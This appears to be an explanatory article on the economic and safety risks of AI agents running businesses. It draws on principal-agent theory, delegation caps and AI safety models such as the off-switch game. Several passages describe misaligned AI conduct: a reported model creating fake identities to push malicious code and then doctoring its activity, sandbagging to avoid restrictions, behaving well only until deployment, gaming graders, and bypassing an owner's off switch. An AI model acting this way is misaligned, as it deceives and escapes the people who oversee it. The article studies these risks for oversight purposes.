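# Economic and safety risks when AI agents run businesses

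## What it means for an AI agent to run a business

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal without a person approving each step. Companies use AI agents to set prices, buy inventory, answer customers and write software, and in a few cases an owner has put one in charge of a whole business. Economists treat this as a new case of the old problem of getting someone else to act in one's interest. AI safety researchers, who study unintended harm from AI systems, have another reason to be interested, because a business gives an agent money, contacts and a goal to pursue for months at a time.

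### The parties

The principal is the person or company on whose behalf an agent acts, which here usually means the owner of the business. Delegation means giving the agent authority to make decisions that bind or affect the principal. Both terms predate AI, and a shop owner who employs a human buyer is delegating in the same sense.

Usually one company, the developer, trains the AI model, and another, the deployer, uses an agent built on that model. If a grocery chain buys its stock through an agent that runs on Anthropic's model Claude, the chain is the deployer and Anthropic is the developer. A counterparty is a customer, supplier or other firm that deals with the agent's business, sometimes without knowing it is dealing with an AI.

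A company can own goods and owe money because the law treats it as a legal person, which can hold rights and duties. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) separates this status from legal agency, the capacity to create rights and duties through one's own actions. A newborn child is a legal person without legal agency, while a corporation has both, since it signs contracts and goes to court in its own name. Fourie classes as controversial the question of whether an AI system could have legal agency of its own. When an AI agent orders stock for a company today, the company rather than the agent ordinarily owes the supplier.

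Most companies also have limited liability, which means their owners can lose what they invested but do not owe the company's debts. If an owner puts $10,000 into a company and its AI agent runs up $50,000 in bills, the suppliers can claim whatever the company still has, but usually not the owner's personal property, such as a house.

### Three degrees of delegation

The most limited form of delegation covers a single function, such as pricing, purchasing or customer refunds. An online shop might let an agent read complaints, check them against order records and refund up to $50 without asking anyone. Marx, Maia Avelino and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Have the Knowledge We Need?*, describe a comparable case from car manufacturing, where an AI system inspects the paint on each incoming part and rejects the faulty ones. They argue that the right amount of authority depends on whether the problem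 is routine, how bad a mistake would be, how clear the goal is and how many answers are possible. Paint inspection is easy to delegate by all four criteria. The company has thousands of past examples to train on, the only answers are accept and reject, and a wrong one does little damage. Choosing the site of a new factory is a rare decision with many possible answers, and a mistake would be expensive, so Marx and colleagues would keep people involved.

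An agent that runs a whole business for a human owner makes both sorts of decision. Reordering milk is much like inspecting paint, but the same agent may also choose the product range, hire staff and negotiate a lease. Experiments of this kind include Project Vend, in which Anthropic had Claude run a small shop in its office, and Andon Market, a San Francisco store that an agent manages. The owner still sets the goal, supplies the money and can switch the agent off.

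In an AI-managed company, an AI agent makes the business decisions and there is no human manager. For example, an agent might run a company that sells phone cases online and has its own bank account. The company may have shareholders, but nobody has the job of watching it day to day. A draft law in Delaware, where most large American companies register, is relevant to this arrangement.

### One stock order, from instruction to result

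Marx and colleagues break every company action into a trigger, a decision and its execution, with optional controls on the decision and the execution. Following one order through these stages shows where an owner can no longer see what is happening to it. In an invented example, an agent handles the purchasing for a grocery shop. The shop sells 50 bottles of coffee a week at $5 each. The supplier charges $3 a bottle, and a bottle keeps for four weeks.

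The owner instructs the agent to keep the shelves full, lower the cost per bottle, and ask before spending more than $500 on an order. She does not see how the agent interprets this, and the wording is ambiguous. An "order" could mean one payment or everything the shop buys from one supplier that week.

When stock runs low, the agent looks at past sales, forecasts demand for the next two weeks and plans to buy 100 bottles for $300. The owner does not see the forecast or the options the agent rejected. She can ask the agent to explain its decision in writing, but the explanation may leave out the deciding factor.

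To carry out the plan, the agent needs tools, which are connections to other software: the shop's email account, the supplier's ordering site and a payment card with a $500 limit per charge. The card limit is the only control in this setup. It blocks larger charges but doesn't show the owner the emails that came before a smaller one.

The supplier replies with an offer of $2.50 a bottle if the shop buys 300. The card would decline a $750 charge, so the agent places two orders of 150 bottles at $375 each. The owner doesn't see the offer or anything the agent may have promised in return, and she doesn't know whether the reply came from a salesperson or the supplier's own agent.

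She does see the result, and it looks good. The shelves are full, the cost per bottle has fallen from $3 to $2.50, and both payments were within the limit. But the shop can sell only 200 bottles before the rest expire. It paid $750 for 300 bottles when two ordinary orders of 100 would have cost $600, and it will throw away a third of the coffee. The extra $150 appears a month later in a total that also depends on the weather and the competitor across the road.

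Economists call the agent's conduct here a hidden action because the owner cannot observe it directly and must infer it from results. The cost per bottle is a proxy objective, a measurable goal that stands in for the profitable shop the owner wanted. This can happen without malice, and a careless human buyer could have done the same. An AI agent differs partly in speed, since it can place hundreds of orders before the owner next looks at the accounts.

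### How far delegation has gone by late 2026

Agents are now common in big companies. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,719 respondents by the consultancy McKinsey in May and June. At organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion, 40 per cent said they had moved past experiments and pilots and were scaling agents in at least one function, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at about 22 per cent. Most of this work is unlike the coffee order, since respondents most often named IT, knowledge management and software engineering. Advanced manufacturers come closest, with agents in supply chain and inventory management.

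Official American statistics give lower figures, even though they cover AI of any kind and not only agents. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a 2026 working paper from the US Census Bureau, 18 per cent of firms used AI in a business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Weighting firms by their number of employees raises that to 32 per cent. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison charted the Bureau's newer figures up to October, which show 40.7 per cent of firms with 250 or more employees using AI and 23.8 per cent of those with 20 to 49. McKinsey's figures are higher partly because its survey does not represent all firms. As the investor Nathan Benaich points out in *AI adoption in 2026* (2026), 36 per cent of its respondents work at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue.

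A business that uses agents is also very different from one that an agent runs. Zapier (2026), which sells automation software and so has an interest in the result, surveyed more than 500 business leaders, and 88 per cent said their organisations were using or testing agents. Among leaders whose organisations already used them, only 30 per cent said that agents handled most of their tasks without human intervention, and even those organisations had human managers. None of these figures counts businesses managed by an agent, and so few of those are publicly known that they can be listed by name.

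Whether agents will run many more businesses depends in part on how large a job they can finish. The usual measure is the time horizon, which comes from *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs an agent on the same tasks and fits a curve showing how the agent's chance of success changes with the time people needed. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half. It measures the difficulty of tasks in human hours, not how long an agent can be left alone.

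In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), put the best public models at up to 27 hours, with the horizon doubling about every 3.6 months. The doubling time is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10 per cent. But a systematic error in those human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 27-hour horizon could be anything from about 12 to about 62 hours.

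A stock order takes a few minutes, so its length is no obstacle to an agent. Running the shop is harder to place on METR's scale, because the tasks in METR's original suite are self-contained and have answers a computer can check. Much of a manager's work is neither self-contained nor checkable by computer, and agents do worse on such work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents finished real tasks from its researchers without anyone stepping in. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share was 46 per cent in October, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, it was 35 per cent, up from 13 per cent. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) cautions that some of the rise may come from researchers choosing better what to delegate.

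Models' judgment is weaker still, though it is also improving. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR still rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" on this work, whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it.

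A success rate of one half would also ruin most shops. Even an agent that gets 99 orders in 100 right has only about a 13 per cent chance (0.99 to the power of 200) of placing 200 orders without a mistake, assuming its mistakes are independent. METR publishes no horizon at 99 per cent reliability, because measuring it accurately would need many more tasks, and very short ones. A business can survive many small mistakes, but how much damage they do depends on whether anyone notices them in time.

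### Economic risks and safety risks

The economic risks of delegation are harms that badly run firms have always caused. An agent can lose the owner's money, as in the coffee order. It can defraud customers or suppliers to improve its results. Agents working for rival sellers can keep prices above competitive levels. An agent can also do more damage than its company can pay for, and the victims then bear the rest of the loss because limited liability protects the owners.

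The safety risks are that an agent pursues goals nobody chose, or gains resources that people cannot take back. Developers train a model instead of writing out its goals, so they cannot be sure what it will aim at in a new situation. Even a harmless goal can lead to trouble. Fourie describes instrumental goals, which nobody programmed into a system but which help it reach the goal it was given. His example, which he calls anecdotal, comes from the UK AI Security Institute's tests of Mythos 5, a then-unreleased Anthropic model. During a cyber-security exercise, the model looked up the people who maintained a piece of software, created several fake identities and tried to trick one maintainer into approving malicious code. When someone challenged it, it altered its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

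Money is useful for almost any goal, and a business is a lawful way to get it. An agent with a company's bank account can also rent computers, hire people and sign contracts, and each of these makes the agent harder to stop without hurting someone who depends on the business.

The same act can be an economic risk or a safety risk, depending on why the agent did it. If the agent in the grocery shop split its coffee order because it thought the $500 limit applied to each payment, the owner has a $150 purchasing problem. If it split the order to keep her from stepping in, the agent is working around her control. She can't tell which from her bank statement, because it shows two payments of $375 in both cases.

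## How economists model decisions handed to an agent

The grocer in the coffee example could see the cost per bottle but not how her agent had arrived at it. Economists call this problem moral hazard and have studied it since the 1970s, with employees, contractors and insured drivers in mind. They first asked how to reward someone whose conduct is hidden, and later what to forbid and when to check. Software needs no pay, so their results on pay apply less well to AI agents than their results on measurement and limits do.

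### Paying for results

Bengt Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), sets out the basic model. Suppose the grocer employs a human buyer. He chooses how much effort, e, to put into the job, and she cannot observe it. She sees only a result, x = e + ε, where ε stands for everything outside his control, such as the weather. Before he starts, she commits to a reward rule s(x), which fixes his pay for each possible result, and she keeps the rest, x − s(x). Effort costs him c(e). Effort here can be anything that helps her and that he would rather not do, not just hard work.

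The rule must leave the buyer at least as well off as his next-best job would, or he will turn it down. It must also lead him, once he knows it, to choose for himself the effort she is counting on.

The simplest rule pays a fixed salary plus a share α of the result. The buyer then works harder until a little more effort costs him exactly α. With α = 1 he collects the whole gain from any extra effort, so he does what the owner would do in his place. But he also bears all the luck, and people want compensation for bearing risk. Balancing the two gives the best share:

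α = 1 / (1 + r·σ²·c″)

Here r is the buyer's dislike of risk, σ² is the variance of the luck, and c″ is how quickly extra effort becomes harder for him. If c″ is 1, σ² is 4 and r is 0.25, he should get half of the result. If he doesn't mind risk, r is zero and he should get all of it. The owner can then charge him a fixed fee and let him keep the profit, which economists call selling the firm to the agent.

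### Which signals belong in the contract

The owner can often see more than the final result. In an earlier paper, Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, worked out when a further signal y is worth using. It is valuable if and only if it carries information about the agent's action that x does not already carry. Formally, y is useless when the joint probability of x and y, given action a, splits into two factors:

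f(x, y; a) = g(x, y)·h(x, a)

The action appears only in the factor that doesn't contain y, so once the owner knows x, she can learn nothing more from y about what the agent did.

Holmström's example is a repairman whose pay depends on how long a machine runs before it breaks down. The machine can fail because of a part he maintains or one he never touches. If the owner can find out which part failed, the best contract pays the repairman more for the same running time when the failure was outside his control. Even imprecise information from casual supervision helps if it costs nothing, because the contract can give it a small weight.

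By the same reasoning, the grocer should look at the sales of the competitor across the road. Her agent has no influence over them, but they help her tell bad purchasing from a slow month. She would learn more from the agent's emails with the supplier. The theorem doesn't show how much a signal is worth, so she can't use it to decide whether to pay for one. It also assumes she knows how the signal depends on the agent's conduct. If an agent can edit its own activity log, a clean log is weak evidence that it behaved well.

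### Jobs with more than one task

Most jobs consist of several tasks, and some are much easier to measure than others. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, showed how much this changes the advice on pay. Suppose a shopkeeper divides effort between sales, e1, and care for customers, e2, and maximises

b·e1 + s·e2 − [½(e1² + e2²) + ½·e1·e2]

The reward for sales is b. The weight s represents whatever makes the shopkeeper look after customers, such as a small bonus for good reviews or pride in the job. The expression in square brackets is the cost of effort, and its last term makes each task more costly as the shopkeeper does more of the other.

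At the shopkeeper's best choice, a little more of either task costs exactly what it earns. That gives two equations, b = e1 + ½·e2 and s = e2 + ½·e1, with the solution

e1 = (4/3)(b − s/2) and e2 = (4/3)(s − b/2)

In the table, s stays at 0.6 and only the reward for sales rises. The last column assumes that a unit of care is worth three times as much to the owner as a unit of sales effort.

| Reward for sales (b) | Sales effort (e1) | Care for customers (e2) | Value to the owner (e1 + 3·e2) |
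|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.60 |
| 1.0 | 0.93 | 0.13 | 1.33 |
| 1.2 | 1.20 | 0 | 1.20 |

Care falls to zero even though the owner never reduced the reward for it. Each extra unit of sales effort displaces half a unit of care, so a bigger sales bonus hurts her whenever care is worth more than twice as much to her as sales. She may not notice for some time, since she sees sales figures daily, while customers leave over months.

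Holmström and Milgrom also prove that the best contract is a fixed wage with no bonus if the business is worth nothing without care, the owner cannot measure care at all, and the shopkeeper finds care and sales equally tiring. They assume that people enjoy working up to a point, so a shopkeeper on a fixed wage still does some work and is willing to divide it as the owner asks. Any sales bonus, however small, would shift all of that work to sales. They use this to explain why home renovation contracts rarely reward finishing on time, even though delays are common and easy to measure. A builder in a hurry would skimp on quality that the homeowner can't judge.

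Holmström uses the American bank Wells Fargo as a real example. The bank measured its branch managers' sales every day, and as the targets rose, some managers opened accounts for customers without telling them. The accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million, and it paid $185 million in penalties.

Applying the example to an AI shopkeeper is only an illustration, and the numbers in the table don't come from a real agent. The weight b would stand for how strongly training and instructions push the agent towards sales, and s for how strongly they push it towards treating customers well. An AI agent's tasks can compete even though it doesn't get tired, because its computing budget is limited and a refund that pleases a customer also lowers this month's revenue.

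### How much discretion to give

If bonuses do harm, an owner can use rules instead. Holmström and Milgrom find that the harder it is to measure someone's work, the more an employer should restrict what else they may do. An employer can safely let a salesperson on commission run private errands in working hours, but needs tighter rules for an official on a fixed wage. The grocer's $500 card limit is such a restriction.

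Deciding how tightly to limit an agent is called the delegation problem, which goes back to Holmström's work in the 1970s. The owner decides which actions to allow but doesn't pay for results. The agent knows something she doesn't and wants something slightly different. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) applies a standard version of the problem to AI agents. For example, suppose the right size for a shop's order is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1,000. The agent knows the right size but always prefers to order $250 more. The owner's loss is the square of the error, so one large mistake is worse for her than several small ones that add up to the same amount.

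The best cap equals the top of the range minus the agent's bias, which is $750. It limits the agent's order whenever the shop needs more than $500 of stock. The average need in those cases is $750, so the capped order matches the owner's best single guess. By the formula of Bergemann and colleagues, the owner's loss under this cap is a third lower than if the agent ordered freely, and half of what it would be if she ordered $500 every time. A larger bias calls for a lower cap. At a bias of $500, the agent's knowledge is worth nothing to the owner, and she might as well place the fixed order herself.

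The owner will rarely know the bias exactly. Bergemann and colleagues show that a single cap is still the best rule as long as no possible bias is too large. The formula then replaces the bias with the square root of the sum of the squared average bias and the variance. An agent with an average bias of $200 and a standard deviation of $150 gets the same $750 cap as an agent with a known bias of $250. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) assumes that the owner knows only the largest bias the agent could have and nothing about how likely each order size is. Her safest rule sets the limits partly at random and treats the agent as if it had that largest bias.

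Limiting an agent's actions does not guarantee control over decisions. In 1997, the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, the ability to get one's choice carried out. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies this distinction to AI systems that draft options for a manager. If an agent shortlists three suppliers and the owner picks one, the owner has formal authority, but the agent has already ruled out every supplier not on the list.

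Aghion and Tirole also found a drawback to staying in control. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains that an agent has less reason to gather information if it expects its principal to overrule it. The principal can therefore gain by staying uninformed, because she then has no grounds to interfere. This probably doesn't apply to most AI agents, which collect information when told to, whether or not anyone later overrules them. Staying uninformed would also leave the grocer unable to spot a bad order.

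### When random checks deter

An owner who read every email would save no time by delegating, so she has to check a sample. Suppose misconduct gains the agent G, she checks each order with probability p, and a check always reveals what happened. Let P be the penalty, including any gain the agent has to give back. Misconduct doesn't pay if

p·P > G

If splitting an order gains the agent $150 and the principal checks one order in a hundred, the penalty has to exceed $15,000 to deter it, or $1,500 if the principal checks one in ten. Holmström noted in 1979 that when a check reveals the action exactly and penalties can be very high, even an extremely small chance of a check is enough.

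This works only if the penalty takes away something the agent has and values, so it fails against a company too poor to pay. The agent must also be unable to tell which orders she will check. If checks can be wrong, a high penalty might ruin an honest agent.

Holmström also considers checking only after a bad result, which saves money. That would not have helped the grocer, because the coffee order looked like a success for a month. A random check might have caught the problem in the first week.

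### Gaps in the instructions

All of these models assume that the owner can put what she wants into a rule. A contract that fixed the agent's reward for every action in every circumstance would align the agent's interests perfectly with the owner's. Economists call this a complete contingent contract. In practice nobody can write one, because people fail to foresee circumstances, drafting takes time, and courts cannot enforce terms about facts they cannot verify. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that designers of AI systems run into the same limits when they specify a goal, so they should expect every proxy objective to leave something out.

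Economists argue that when a contract doesn't cover a decision, the right to make it should go to the party whose decisions outside the contract most affect total profit. Sometimes that means selling the firm to the agent. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that the equivalent for an AI system is to reward it for how the whole business does as well as for its narrow task. For example, the reward for software that tags photos on a social network might also depend on advertising revenue and bad publicity. This covers more of what the company cares about, but revenue depends on many other things, so it is a much noisier measure of what the software did.

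Contracts between people also rely on unwritten terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use a known example of a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. When a vase is in its path, the robot knocks it over because breaking it doesn't reduce the reward. A human mover with the same contract would walk around it. Courts and customs add an implied term against breaking things, and a mover who ignores it might have to pay for the vase, lose the job or feel ashamed. A fixed rule to protect vases wouldn't solve the problem, because nobody would mind a broken vase if the boxes held urgently needed medical equipment. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems need a way to consult human norms as situations arise.

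They were writing about systems that learn from a reward function alone. Agents built on language models are trained on a great deal of human writing and can usually tell that people don't want their vases broken, so that part of the problem is smaller than it was in 2018. But the mover also has something to lose by ignoring the norm, and it is much less clear that an AI agent does.

### Which assumptions survive when the agent is software

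An AI agent has no other job to turn down, so its pay doesn't have to match a next-best offer. It also needs no extra pay for bearing risk, unless training has given it something like a dislike of risk. Without that dislike, r is zero, and under the formula for α the agent's reward would depend entirely on the result. Bergemann and colleagues point out that a developer can reward an AI agent without spending money, for example by doubling the score for good conduct in training.

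The multitask problem remains, however, because it comes from poor measurement, and Holmström and Milgrom's fixed-wage result holds even for an agent that doesn't mind risk. An owner who tells an agent to maximise this month's profit sets a high b on the part of the job she can measure and relies on the developer's training for s.

Deterrence is harder to apply to AI agents. Software loses nothing when it is fined, and an agent may or may not try to avoid being shut down or replaced, so there may be no penalty P to put into the inequality. Checks are still useful because the owner can cancel an order, lower the cap or report the fault to the developer. But without deterrence, checking one order in a hundred catches only about one bad order in a hundred. The owner is more likely to detect a recurring fault, with an 87 per cent chance of finding at least one bad order if the agent places 200.

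Every copy of an AI agent may have the same fault. Comparing two human buyers helps an employer tell bad work from bad luck, because they rarely make the same mistake in the same week. Two copies of one agent might, and comparing them would then hide the fault. But when one shop discovers a fault, the finding is useful to every other shop with the same agent.

A developer can also test an agent over thousands of simulated weeks before anyone relies on it, which no employer can do with a person. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) notes that such testing assumes the agent cannot tell a simulation from real work. If it can, it may behave well only until it is deployed. In a 2024 model by Chen and colleagues, as summarised in *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025), an owner could use the agent's uncertainty by mixing tests with real tasks and not revealing which is which. If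 the agent cannot fully remember earlier tasks and the owner can run enough tests, the owner gets the best possible outcome. A misaligned agent either slips up eventually or keeps behaving well to avoid detection. An agent that keeps notes on past orders would not fit the model's assumption of imperfect memory.

Test scores can also tempt an agent to hide what it can do. Bergemann and colleagues assume that a capable agent can pretend to be less capable, while a weak one cannot fake ability. They then ask whether an owner should set the cap according to the score:

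- If more capable agents are less biased, she gives higher scorers a higher cap. No agent gains by scoring low, and she does as well as if she had known its ability and bias all along.
- If more capable agents are more biased, she would like to give higher scorers a lower cap. They would then score low on purpose, which AI researchers call sandbagging. Testing gains her nothing, and the best she can do is set one cap for every agent.

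Bergemann and colleagues leave open which case describes real AI models, but they cite experiments in which models underperformed on purpose after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions.

Classical theory takes the agent's preferences as given, but a developer can change an AI agent's preferences by retraining it. Retraining doesn't always justify giving the agent more freedom. Suppose it cuts the average bias from $200 to $150 but raises the standard deviation from $150 to $200, because the remaining faults are harder to predict. The best cap stays at $750. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also raise the possibility, which they call speculative, that an advanced system might withhold information to stop people from changing its goal.

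Economists can model an AI agent without settling whether it has preferences. Bergemann and colleagues require only that its choices be consistent, because economists can then describe the agent as if it were maximising something. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) does not require even consistency. It treats a personal shopping agent as a rule that turns information about the user and prices into recommendations. The agent counts as misaligned if it recommends more expensive products to users it infers to be rich, most clearly when they have asked it not to. An owner could run a similar test on a purchasing agent.

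Some evidence suggests that what the principal knows affects how AI models behave. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes a 2023 online shopping experiment in which Phelps and Ranson gave models competing goals. The models' choices could change depending on who knew what, and their earlier training sometimes overrode the user's wishes.

Owners can be unclear about their own preferences too. According to *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), a 2025 study by Imas and colleagues found that people differ widely in how well they can tell an AI agent what they want, and that those who do it badly get worse results.

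Classical theory applies almost unchanged to the company that sells the agent. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) models a seller who privately chooses which AI model to run and how many tokens (the small chunks of text used to measure usage) to spend. More tokens improve the work, but with diminishing returns. A seller who charges by usage has an incentive to spend more tokens than the work needs. If the seller instead receives a share α of the value, it switches models when α crosses a threshold, which the buyer has to consider when setting α. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (2026) extends this analysis to subscriptions and pay-as-you-go services, which have no fixed end. It also cites research on checking whether sellers provide the model they advertise. Because sellers have revenue and a reputation to lose, penalties can deter them even if they would not deter the software itself.

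### Models of agents that may be misaligned

In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang study a principal who doesn't know whether an AI wants to help or harm her. In their example, a doctor knows that a risky treatment works for 40 per cent of patients. She gains 1 for treating someone who needs it, loses 1 for treating someone who doesn't, and gets 0 for not treating a patient. She gives the AI a new fact about the patients that splits them into groups of 40 and 60 per cent, and asks how that fact relates to their need for treatment.

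In the best case, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment and the AI reports this truthfully. Her average payoff is 0.4. In the worst case, the same patients need treatment, but the AI reports that nobody in the smaller group does and that two thirds of the larger group do. Two thirds of 60 per cent is 40 per cent, so the report fits what she already knows. She treats the whole larger group, none of whom need it, and her average payoff is −0.6.

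Fudenberg and Liang propose limiting how many patients the AI's answer can affect. Suppose only 25 per cent of patients need treatment, and the doctor gives the AI a fact that separates 1 per cent of them from the rest. A lie can then lead her to mistreat at most 1 per cent. In return she gives up most of the possible benefit, so how tightly she should limit the AI's influence depends on how much weight she puts on the worst case. Fudenberg and Liang assume that a misaligned AI knows the truth and tries to do as much damage as possible. Their worst case therefore overstates the harm from a shop agent that merely over-orders coffee.

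*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) examines how well aligned an agent must be before it makes sense to hand it decisions. To hand over every type of decision, the principal needs an agent whose values are almost identical to hers and whose judgment she fully trusts. Handing over one type of decision can make sense even with moderate misalignment, if the agent is much better informed or can do things she can't.

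These models consider one principal at a time. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, models a whole economy of firms that use AI agents. Each firm has a fixed amount of AI computing capacity, which its agent divides between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing a performance test without doing the job. The agent values both the firm's expected profit and a proxy score from the unauthorised task. The owner knows this but cannot prevent it. As agents across the economy divert more capacity, they make it more likely that a shared loss will destroy part of every firm's output. This loss reduces profits but does not affect the agents' proxy scores.

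Market prices partly restrain diversion. When agents divert capacity, firms need fewer workers and wages fall. Cheaper labour makes each remaining unit of useful AI work more profitable, so an agent gives up more profit if it diverts another unit. But diversion also raises the risk of a common loss, which encourages more diversion because profits are less worth pursuing if they may be wiped out. The economy can therefore settle in either of two states. Agents may divert little, which keeps the risk low and profit worth pursuing, or divert a lot, which creates a risk that gives them a reason to continue.

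Firms in the one-sector version also tend to buy too much AI capacity, since each ignores the risk it adds for the others. Pinter gives a two-sector example where one sector buys too little. More checking by every firm doesn't necessarily make people better off, because it raises wages, which makes useful AI work less profitable and cancels some of the improvement. Moving a little spending from new capacity to checking can help.

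To gauge the size of these effects, Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible values. Their central answers imply a single outcome with fairly little diversion, but their pessimistic scenarios imply much larger losses. These answers are informed guesses, and Pinter calls the exercise exploratory. The reassuring result also depends on the agent placing some value on profit. In the same model, an agent that valued only its proxy score would divert all of its capacity, regardless of wages.

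## How safety researchers model an agent whose goals differ from its owner's

Economists base their models on the conflict between the owner's interests and the employee's, such as free time or a better job. Software starts with no such interests, but *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) argues that a conflict still arises, because nobody can write a reward that produces the right behaviour in every situation.

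A business owner's instruction is a proxy objective, like the grocer's request for a lower cost per bottle, and the developer has also trained the model on proxies. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times, an automated grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. If the grader for a coding task checks only whether the program passes a set of tests, a program that passes them by a trick earns the same score as an honest solution.

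A model can also learn the wrong goal from a grader that makes no mistakes. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of a game-playing agent rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin.

### What happens to the things a goal leaves out

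In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a principal who gives an agent an incomplete objective. The principal cares about L attributes of the world, and her utility rises with each of them. The objective includes only J of these, where J < L. Resources are limited, so past some point the agent can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute has a minimum value, and the agent keeps changing the attributes until its objective can rise no further.

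Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers tell the agent to maximise only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. The table shows one possible path from an invented starting point, where no value can fall below zero.

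| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Agent's score | Principal's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The agent does useful work at first, and utility peaks at 20. In the last step, it gives up two units of diversity and well-being to gain 0.14 of revenue and engagement. This raises its own score, which gives no weight to diversity or well-being.

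The same thing happens in the general model. If an omitted attribute is still above its floor, the agent can lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that its objective includes. So if the agent settles anywhere, every omitted attribute must be at its floor.

This need not be a disaster. For the principal's loss to grow beyond any limit, two conditions must hold:

- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough to do that much damage.
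- Moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or very bad for her. Diminishing returns are roughly enough to ensure this: the more she has of something, the less a further unit of resources spent on it is worth to her.

When both conditions hold, the owner loses in the end, whichever attributes she picked and however the agent works. If extra revenue never lost its value to her, it could make up for any damage elsewhere. Limited liability also limits a shop owner's losses, but suppliers and customers may lose more.

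The model assumes an agent that never stops optimising, but many real agents stop when they finish a task. Limiting how hard an agent optimises is a proposed remedy, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper among the works on this approach.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse other remedies, including one in which the agent holds constant every attribute that its score omits. The agent could then raise its score only by raising the principal's utility, but it would have to protect a long list of things that nobody has written down.

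The principal could instead revise the objective at regular intervals. This guarantees nothing if the agent might wreck an omitted attribute for a trivial gain, because her only safe choice would then be to switch the agent off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the agent sacrifices omitted attributes only as far as this raises its score. At each revision, the principal should then name the attributes that currently give her the most extra utility per unit of resources. At the start of the table, those are revenue and engagement, where a unit of resources adds seven times as much utility as it does in the other two attributes. Midway, a unit adds the same utility in all four, and she should stop the agent. If she combines the two remedies, revising the objective often and holding everything outside it fixed, she reaches her best possible outcome.

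Revising the objective works only if the agent lets its owner do so and changes the world slowly enough for her to react. An agent that places hundreds of orders between her checks of the accounts may already be far past the point where she benefits most.

### When an agent gains by accepting correction

"The Off-Switch Game", by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, examines whether an agent would let its owner switch it off. The agent has a plan worth U to its owner. It wants whatever is best for her but doesn't know U. It can carry out the plan without asking, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the plan and wait for her to either approve it or switch the agent off.

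Suppose it thinks the plan has a 60 per cent chance of gaining her $100 and a 40 per cent chance of losing her $50. Acting without asking is worth $40 on average (0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 50). If she always judges correctly, she will approve the plan only when it is good, so asking is worth $60. The agent gains $20 by leaving the off switch alone. In general, its gain from waiting is

Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0]·Pr(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0]·Pr(U < 0) }

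The agent's expected gain from leaving the switch enabled is the smaller of the expected benefit from a good plan ($60 here) and the expected harm from a bad one ($20). This gain is never negative, so an agent with a perfectly rational owner never has a reason to disable the switch.

The owner may make mistakes, however. If she decides wrongly with probability q, asking her is worth 60 − 80q dollars, and the agent does better to bypass her once q exceeds 25 per cent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car should not let the toddler switch it off. An agent that is certain the plan is worth $100 will bypass its owner if there is any chance that she will refuse.

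They also work out the case where the agent's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ²·E[π′] − |μ|·Pr(C)

Here π′ measures how much the owner's chance of approving rises as the plan gets better, and Pr(C) is the chance that she overrules the agent's best guess. The more uncertain the agent is, the more reason it has to ask her, provided that her decisions track what is good for her. If it already has a strong opinion for or against the plan, it has more reason to act on that opinion without asking.

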